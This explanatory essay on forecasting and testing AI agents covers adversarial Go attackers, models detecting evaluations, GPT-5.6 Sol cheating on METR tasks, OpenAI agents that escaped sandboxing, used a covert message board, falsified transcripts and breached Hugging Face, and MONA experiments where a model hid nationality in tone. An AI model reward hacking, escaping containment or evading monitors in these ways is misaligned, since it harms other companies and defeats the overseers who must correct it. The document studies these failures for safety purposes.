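The defences helped, but none of the three held against newly trained attackers. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games won only 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But the May 2024 network, the latest version tested, still lost more than half its games to one of the new attackers.

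Repeating the test that found a failure can show whether a fix stops that particular attack, but not whether it stops modified versions of it. One defended version of the Go program KataGo never lost to Wang and colleagues' original attacker. When Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended version, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%.

A weakness that takes a dedicated program to find may never come up in ordinary games, so KataGo's record against ordinary opponents remains a good guide to how it will do against them. An agent that reads web pages and email is more exposed, because strangers can write what it reads, and some of them have reasons to look for weaknesses. Go should also be one of the easier cases to defend, since the rules are fixed and an attacker has a limited choice of moves. Tseng and colleagues think a full defence may be possible if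 developers can train against a large enough variety of attacks.

### Agents that may be too dangerous to test

Losing a game of Go during a test does no damage. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, considered agents whose failure in a test could itself be a disaster. The five researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were concerned with agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Their argument goes roughly like this:

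1. The agent's objective is to get as much reward as possible over a long period.
2. People can withhold the reward. The agent can therefore expect more reward if it removes their control, and has a strong incentive to do so if it gets the opportunity.
3. People would stop the agent if they knew this, so it also has an incentive to deceive them.
4. If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control, the test is dangerous, because a sufficiently capable agent may succeed.
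5. If a test gives it no real opportunity, the agent may recognise this and behave well, so the test is uninformative.
6. Testing therefore can't establish that such an agent is safe.

Cohen and his co-authors conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. This conclusion also depends on there being no other way to establish an agent's safety, such as a proof about its design. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, presents the dilemma as a question: how can anyone find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the chance to do so?

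One objection to the first premise is that training an agent with reward does not necessarily produce one that wants reward. The maze agent in Hubinger and colleagues' example might have learned to go to doors or to red things instead. Cohen and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by extending the argument to long-term planning agents in general. An agent that wants red things for the next hundred years also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. But an agent that only wants to finish this afternoon's task has much less to gain from lasting control, and some agents may not pursue any goal consistently enough for the argument to apply.

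Another objection is that the fourth and fifth premises leave out some useful tests. Developers can offer an agent a real but small opportunity, such as an extra hour of computing time that it has no permission to use, or a fake opportunity that looks real. If the agent takes either one, developers learn that it will act without permission, and little harm is done. A patient agent might decline both and wait for something better, so good behaviour in these tests is weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

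Developers can also test a series of gradually more capable agents and stop when one misbehaves. This works if the tendency to misbehave appears before the ability to hide it. Cohen and colleagues limit their claim to "sufficiently capable" agents, so graded tests might give a warning before agents reach that level. But the fifth premise could become true of an agent long before the fourth, because recognising a test is probably much easier than escaping human control.

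### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. The researchers gave the models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect performance would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Three companies had several models in the study, and in each case the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

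A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously, provided the models answer honestly. They also cite two findings from 2025 about models that raised the subject themselves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs where it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

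Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their agent would misbehave in real use. Suppose also that an agent of this kind recognises a test 80% of the time and behaves well when it does, but otherwise misbehaves. One clean test, meaning a test without misbehaviour, lowers the 10% only to about 8%. Ten clean tests lower it to about 1% if the agent recognises each test independently. But if it recognises tests by a feature that all ten share, such as an invented company name, the ten provide no more evidence than one. Li and colleagues accordingly describe results from an easily recognised test as conditional. Developers who use such results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, have to allow for the possibility that the test changed the model's behaviour.

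Models also mistake real use for tests. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, the models mistook them for tests about half the time. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might behave well in much of its real work too. Developers can hardly rely on this, though, because the mistakes could become rarer as models improve.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Researchers altered the model's activations in a way that made it worse at telling tests from real use, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by 7.5 percentage points. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect.

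This may not show that the model behaves better when it notices a test, because the same change may also weaken its tendency to refuse. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind cannot distinguish the two explanations. Evidence from ordinary behaviour is no more conclusive, since *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports only a correlation between models mentioning that they are being tested and refusing more often.

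*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether models show less self-preservation when they are aware of being tested. Suppressing this awareness in two models did not increase the self-preservation either one showed, although an increase would be expected if they had been hiding it. Increasing the awareness of one of them, a 49-billion-weight version of Llama, reduced its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppression may have had little effect on this model because it hardly ever mentioned being tested anyway.

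A bad test result can also be misleading. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models sometimes misbehave in tests because they are trying to do what researchers seem to expect. In its experiments, models trained to be more sycophantic became better at noticing signs of a test. If the paper is right, some of the scheming that evaluators observe might not occur in real use.

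### How long is GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon?

An agent can also exploit a test without hiding anything. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

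METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

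METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour estimate treats cheating as failure, so it is more useful for judging how much honest work the model can do. Someone worried about what the model might achieve by breaking rules would want to count at least some of the cheating, as the estimate of over 270 hours does. But a model that finds an answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it could do 270 hours of work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6 but below Claude Mythos. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals.

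METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported several incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it makes a clean record hard to interpret, since a model that had really improved would also produce one. METR thinks that nobody can distinguish the two cases by testing a finished model from outside, because distinguishing them would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

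### The Hugging Face incident

METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol listed extensive monitoring of internal use among the encouraging signs at OpenAI. Within three weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that this monitoring did not cover. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

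ExploitGym tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to see the models' full ability. It expected each agent to work alone in an isolated virtual computer, without open access to the internet, and had tested this isolation beforehand. But the agents could use a shared internal service for installing software, and some found previously unknown flaws in it. They used the service to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July.

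OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its technical report, published on 26 August, describes several:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced unusual activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the board. The staff on call advised that stopping the run was not required.
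- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI took the shared service offline and fixed the flaws it had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not understand at the time what the communication between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Part of the failure was therefore organisational. In May, nobody could have listed the agents' later moves, but by the end of June staff knew that agents were using the service in ways nobody had intended.

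OpenAI learned other things only by reviewing its records after the incident. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and forbidden communication between agents had both become more common. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because the company had improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

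Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an outside account of why agents took part in the attack. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

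Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible. These agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how the flags had been obtained. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but also reports that many carried on because of what they believed about the scorer.

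The belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent got its flag. The attack therefore could not have improved the agents' scores. Someone who knew that the agents wanted to pass and how the scorer worked would have expected them to submit their flags and stop. Sutton and Barto's maze agents were similarly hard to predict, because they acted on an outdated model of the maze.

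The investigators' reading of the motive is plausible but not certain. It relies largely on about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought. These were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of those examined contained falsified passages, all of them small. The agents did not all share one motive either, and OpenAI quotes some that called the activity unethical and refused to take part. One of the investigators, an expert on such risks, later wrote an essay titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

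The incident supports Cohen and colleagues' claim that tests can be dangerous, since a test that OpenAI thought was contained harmed another company. It is also some evidence for their premise about reward, because the agents went to great lengths to get a passing score. But the test also revealed tendencies that OpenAI had not noticed in training, and many agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

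OpenAI then measured how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Suppose a model does this in 1% of runs without those protections and 0.01% with them. Developers who ran 3,000 tests with the protections would have a 74% chance of seeing no attempts, while the same number of tests without them would produce about 30. Testing without the protections is much more likely to expose the tendency, but each attempt is also more dangerous if the isolation fails.

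## What can developers predict without predicting each action?

Someone who could not have listed the steps that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face could still have made a rougher forecast. Internet access helps with almost any difficult task, so developers can expect a capable agent stuck on a test to look for it.

### Forecasting from goals

This forecast relies on what Bostrom later named instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Computing power, money, information and staying switched on are useful for many purposes. An observer who doesn't know an agent's ultimate goal may therefore still predict that it will seek them.

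Suppose an agent stands in a hall with three doors. Two lead to one room each, and the third leads to a corridor with eight rooms. The agent wants to reach one of these ten rooms, but an observer has no idea which. The observer should expect an 80% chance that the agent takes the corridor, because eight of the ten possible goals lie that way. Being switched off is like a door to a single room, because it best serves very few goals.

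The 80% figure depends on the observer not knowing the agent's goal. If developers had successfully trained the agent to go to the room behind the first door, they should predict that it will choose the first door. Pursuing a subgoal can also make an agent less likely to finish its task. Suppose an agent that seeks forbidden internet access has a 10% chance of getting caught and stopped. If it has a 90% chance of finishing its task without access and a 95% chance with it, seeking access lowers its overall chance to about 86% (0.9 × 0.95). But if access would raise its chance from 1% to 50%, the agent does better by seeking it, because its overall chance rises to 45%.

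This fits OpenAI's test, where the agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Developers could use the same reasoning to decide where to look for problems, starting with the tasks an agent can't finish honestly. They could not use it to predict which software flaw the agent will exploit.

Developers can make some mistakes about an agent's goal and still predict its subgoals, since an agent that wants doors and one that wants red things may both resist being switched off. But such mistakes would make them wrong about where the agent will end up, as Hubinger and colleagues' maze shows. Developers also have to know what the agent believes, including false beliefs like the one OpenAI's agents had about their scorer.

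Reasoning from an AI's goals does not help developers predict the incoherent failures that Hägele and colleagues studied. For example, an agent might delete a folder because it misread a path, not because the deletion served a subgoal.

### Forecasting success and failure

A company that gives an agent a job may only need to know whether the job will go well. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a research programme for making such forecasts. It distinguishes a system's behaviour trace, the full record of what the system does, from validity indicators, which are measurable results such as whether an answer was correct or a passenger arrived safely. People often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced themselves, so predicting the whole trace may be impractical or even undesirable. Developers may still be able to predict a validity indicator, just as physicists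 can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule.

The paper illustrates this with six systems that drive cars. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, but they fail in different conditions. One system's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is. Two more depend on both. For the last two, no simple rule based on these features predicts their results well.

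In an extreme version of this example, two cars each complete 62.5% of their trips. The first completes every trip on straight roads and none on winding ones, while the second fails at random. The first car's owner can always arrive by taking it only on straight roads, but the second car's owner can use the average only to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The paper defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any affordable predictor can achieve. With the squared error, and a result v that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is

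Q = min<sub>p∈F</sub> E[(p − v)²],

where p is the predicted probability of success and F is the set of predictors that one can afford to build. For the first car, Q is 0 as long as the predictor can use the shape of the road. For the second, the best forecast is 0.625 on every trip, which gives 0.625 × 0.375² + 0.375 × 0.625², or about 0.23. A system may therefore be unpredictable for someone with little data and predictable for someone with more.

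An assessor is a model that predicts whether another system will succeed at a task. It is trained on records of the system's past successes and failures, and it does not have to repeat the system's computation. The paper describes a case in which researchers trained a small assessor to predict whether versions of GPT-3 would succeed at reformatting data. They rejected every task that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, so the share of correct answers among the attempted tasks rose from 55.2% to 69.2%. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly better, but the researchers had to run GPT-3 to get it.

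A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so developers have to balance predictability against performance. In a competition where agents had to navigate a simulated arena, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should take priority over performance. That seems right for a car, but less obviously so for a program that suggests mathematical proofs, since a reader can check each proof and discard the bad ones.

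### Ability scales and unfamiliar tasks

An assessor trained on one kind of task may be useless for another. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by describing all tasks on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics for features such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the task is. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

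A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we would predict failure because the second demand is well above the second ability. Zhou and colleagues got better forecasts by training an assessor on the demand ratings and an additional rating of how hard the answer is to guess.

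They tested this on 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. The table gives the chance that an assessor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. Using a model's average success rate as the forecast would also score 0.5, because the forecast would be the same for every question.

| Questions in the test | Assessor using the ratings | Language model trained on the question text | Assessor using word statistics |
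|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The forecasts were also well calibrated. Even on unfamiliar benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, so a developer could estimate the success rate for a batch of questions more accurately than the result for any single question.

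The score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks for o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for the less capable GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a shortage of varied and very difficult questions. Developers of a system that passes nearly every existing test will have the same problem, because an assessor will have few failures to learn from.

The scales also measure ability, and Zhou and colleagues leave others to add scales for tendencies that affect safety. Few of the questions resembled an agent's work. An assessor also can't learn about a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures.

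### Training an agent one step at a time

Developers can also try to train an agent so that it doesn't learn strategies they would fail to understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want if they understood it.

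Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward r it earns at once and with the rewards that follow:

r<sub>i</sub> + γr<sub>i+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>i+2</sub> + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An agent can therefore learn any early action that leads to high reward later, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA replaces the later rewards with the approval of an overseer, a:

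r<sub>i</sub> + a<sub>i</sub>.

The training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer judges how useful this action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to its immediate reward and the overseer's approval.
4. The agent continues to the next step, but no reward from that step counts towards the earlier action.

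Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so easy and thorough tests both get a reward of 0.9. The program then gets 1.0 with easy tests and 0.7 with thorough ones. With γ at 1, ordinary training credits easy tests with 1.9 and thorough tests with 1.6, so the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it gives the agent no reason to make its later work easier.

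Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and identical finances of an English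 applicant with concern. Swapping the nationalities made the ordinarily trained model's decisions much worse but hardly changed those of the MONA model.

The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone.

In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. Agents trained to optimise over many steps learned to push one block in front of the camera and then score with both. With MONA, the agent scored once, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's judgement less accurate, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well. Even when the judgement was very noisy, the researchers could still find a number of steps that gave good performance without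 cheating.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to hide the nationality in a way that influenced the copy, and the cheating returned.

Training with MONA gives developers a reason to expect that any long-term plans the agent learned from it made sense to the overseer, although it does not let them predict the agent's actions. Judging a plan is easier than predicting it because people can often recognise a useful step that they would not have thought of.

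That expectation can still be wrong. A programming agent could cheat in a single step by writing a program that contains the expected answers, and MONA would not prevent this. The agent also has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. If one step is large enough to do serious harm, judging the agent step by step gives little protection. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model may cheat because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. They also cite an argument that a model trained this way may still learn to optimise over longer periods while it works.

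MONA also gives up some good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer could not have foreseen how good the move was, so it would have been difficult to teach with MONA. In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the program is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers want. The loss may be worth accepting where a strategy that nobody understands could equally be a way of fooling the scorer.

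### Permitted actions and formal guarantees

Developers can also limit what an agent can do without changing its training. Farquhar and colleagues mention preventing a computer-using agent from fully deleting a file. The file-tidying agent could then choose its own folders and order of work, and its developers would still know that it won't permanently delete anything with the delete command. This restriction works like a chess program's legality filter, although computer use is less clearly defined than chess.

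Outside chess, an agent can usually reach the same result in several ways. If it can't delete a file, it may be able to overwrite it with an empty one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think such limits work best where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach each outcome.

A proof could cover all the routes at once, but only if it included the effects of the agent's actions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions a framework called Guaranteed Safe AI, which includes a world model that maps a system's outputs to their outcomes. With such a model and an exact description of harm, developers could try to prove, without knowing which actions the agent will choose, that the chance of harm stays below some limit in every situation the model covers.

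However, the proof is only about the world model. In terms of probability,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong).

Suppose developers prove that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if their model is right, but think there is a 1% chance that it is wrong in a way that matters. They can promise only that the chance of harm is no more than about 1%, and proving a tighter limit with the same model won't lower that figure.

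If OpenAI had proved before the Hugging Face incident that no agent could reach the internet, the proof would have rested on the false assumption that the shared service for installing software worked as described. A more capable agent is likely to find more differences between the real world and the model used in a proof.

Guarantees are still valuable for parts of a system that people can describe exactly. For example, developers can describe a program that blocks every outgoing email much more completely than they can describe how an email will affect its reader.

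### Approving a design by reasoning about it

Deep Blue's designers did not check its individual moves in advance. They trusted the design because a program that searches more deeply with a good scoring formula usually plays better. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied a harder version of this problem, called Vingean reflection. They asked how an agent could justifiably trust a more capable successor whose actions it cannot predict.

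Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved the action safe.
2. Anything that these axioms prove is true.
3. Therefore, all the successor's actions will be safe.

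The agent can't prove the second step. Under Löb's theorem (1955), axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true" only when they already prove S. If they could prove this for every statement, they would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent would therefore have to prove separately that each of the successor's actions is safe, which requires predictions it can't make.

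An agent could trust a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own. But that successor could only trust one with weaker axioms still, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Researchers have found partial solutions, some of which use probabilities instead of proofs. Nobody has a complete method for an agent that has limited time to think and acts in the real world.

Developers can still trust a system they build despite the theorem, because people do not reason only from fixed axioms. Their difficulty is that today's language models do not act only on proofs of safety. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's actions have been proven safe, and they need evidence about what training produced.

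### What a safety case would have to show

Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, each covering a system's use in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in guidelines for reinforcement learning that it published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

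The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard. Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. For containment, developers should keep agents inside isolated environments and repeatedly try to break those environments. Monitoring should detect harmful actions as they happen and pause the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company.

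The simplest safety case would show that a model is unable to do serious harm, but developers can't make that case once a model is capable enough. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, undermine monitoring or deliberately do badly in tests. Developers of such a model have to argue that it won't try, or that they would catch it if it did.

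In November 2026, OpenAI arranged for Apollo Research to assess four claims of this kind, to complement OpenAI's own safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the claims and the evidence Apollo will receive, including training data, partly trained versions of models and records of suspicious behaviour. The table matches each claim with relevant evidence and a reason the claim might still be false.

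| Claim | Evidence for it | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' intentions | Training data, grading rules and rewarded attempts | A subversive strategy earned reward and nobody recognised it |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke it | The model recognised the tests |
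| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records | The monitors missed an attempt, or the model had no good opportunity |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Chains of thought, and trials with models known to misbehave | The model needed too little reasoning to write any down |

None of these claims requires forecasting particular actions, but they depend on one another. A clean record in internal use is weak evidence unless the monitors would have detected an attempt. That is harder to show for a model like GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought is less monitorable.

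A safety case may also combine several safeguards. Suppose a model tries to escape in 1% of runs, its containment fails in 1% of attempts, and monitoring misses 10% of escapes. If these events are independent, an undetected escape occurs in one run out of 100,000. But a model clever enough to break containment may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If it avoids them every time it breaks out, an undetected escape occurs in one run out of 10,000. Developers would need evidence about how the safeguards fail together, which is harder to collect than evidence about each one.

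The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the guidelines try to list everything that could go wrong. A developer who deals with 50 listed risks may still have missed another, and a more capable system is more likely to find it. He also wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. Counting these attempts would make a safety case more informative, because they are evidence of what the model will try when a safeguard fails.

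In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI states that it has since added safety cases to its process. It also acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on isolation. By then, OpenAI considered it responsible to train its most advanced models only without live internet access.

### The price of predictability

Most of these restrictions make a system less capable, more expensive or later to arrive.

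| Approach | What developers give up |
|---|---|
| Using a system only where an assessor predicts success | Some tasks that the system would have done well |
| MONA | Good strategies that the overseer can't recognise |
| Limits on actions | Tasks that need the forbidden actions |
| Formal guarantees | Uses that nobody can describe exactly |
| Safety cases | Time, and models that fail the review |

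Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and that stricter isolation significantly delayed research. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer. In September, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond its instructions without asking.

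Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems. They think current agents can do only limited harm, so developers should first improve monitoring, and that MONA may become necessary when agents can cheat without detection. This is reasonable for an agent that writes code for someone to review. It is less convincing after the July 2026 incident for agents that can break into other companies' computers, although better isolation might have stopped the agents in that incident more easily. Farquhar and colleagues also allow for exceptions where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

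The usefulness of a restricted system probably depends on the task, though Alfonseca and colleagues argued that such systems would be useless for problems such as epidemics. For example, a system that designs vaccines may need strategies that no overseer would have thought of, but it does not need to send email.

thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who argued that companies should train agents only if they can guarantee that the agents won't interfere with anyone else's systems. If this guarantee is hard to give, he wrote, that is the company's problem. thezvi would accept some risk of damage, but only if the damage was limited and the company paid for it. To use this exception, a company would have to show that the damage has a limit, which requires one of the forecasts or guarantees described above.

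A company that accepts these drawbacks alone may fall behind competitors that don't. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards. They also propose limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and raising the limit as safety techniques improve. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

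This proposal would keep the gap between the predictor and the system it predicts small. It is less drastic than Cohen and colleagues' proposal not to build certain planning agents, but it requires measuring the gap. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning while its perplexity stayed the same.
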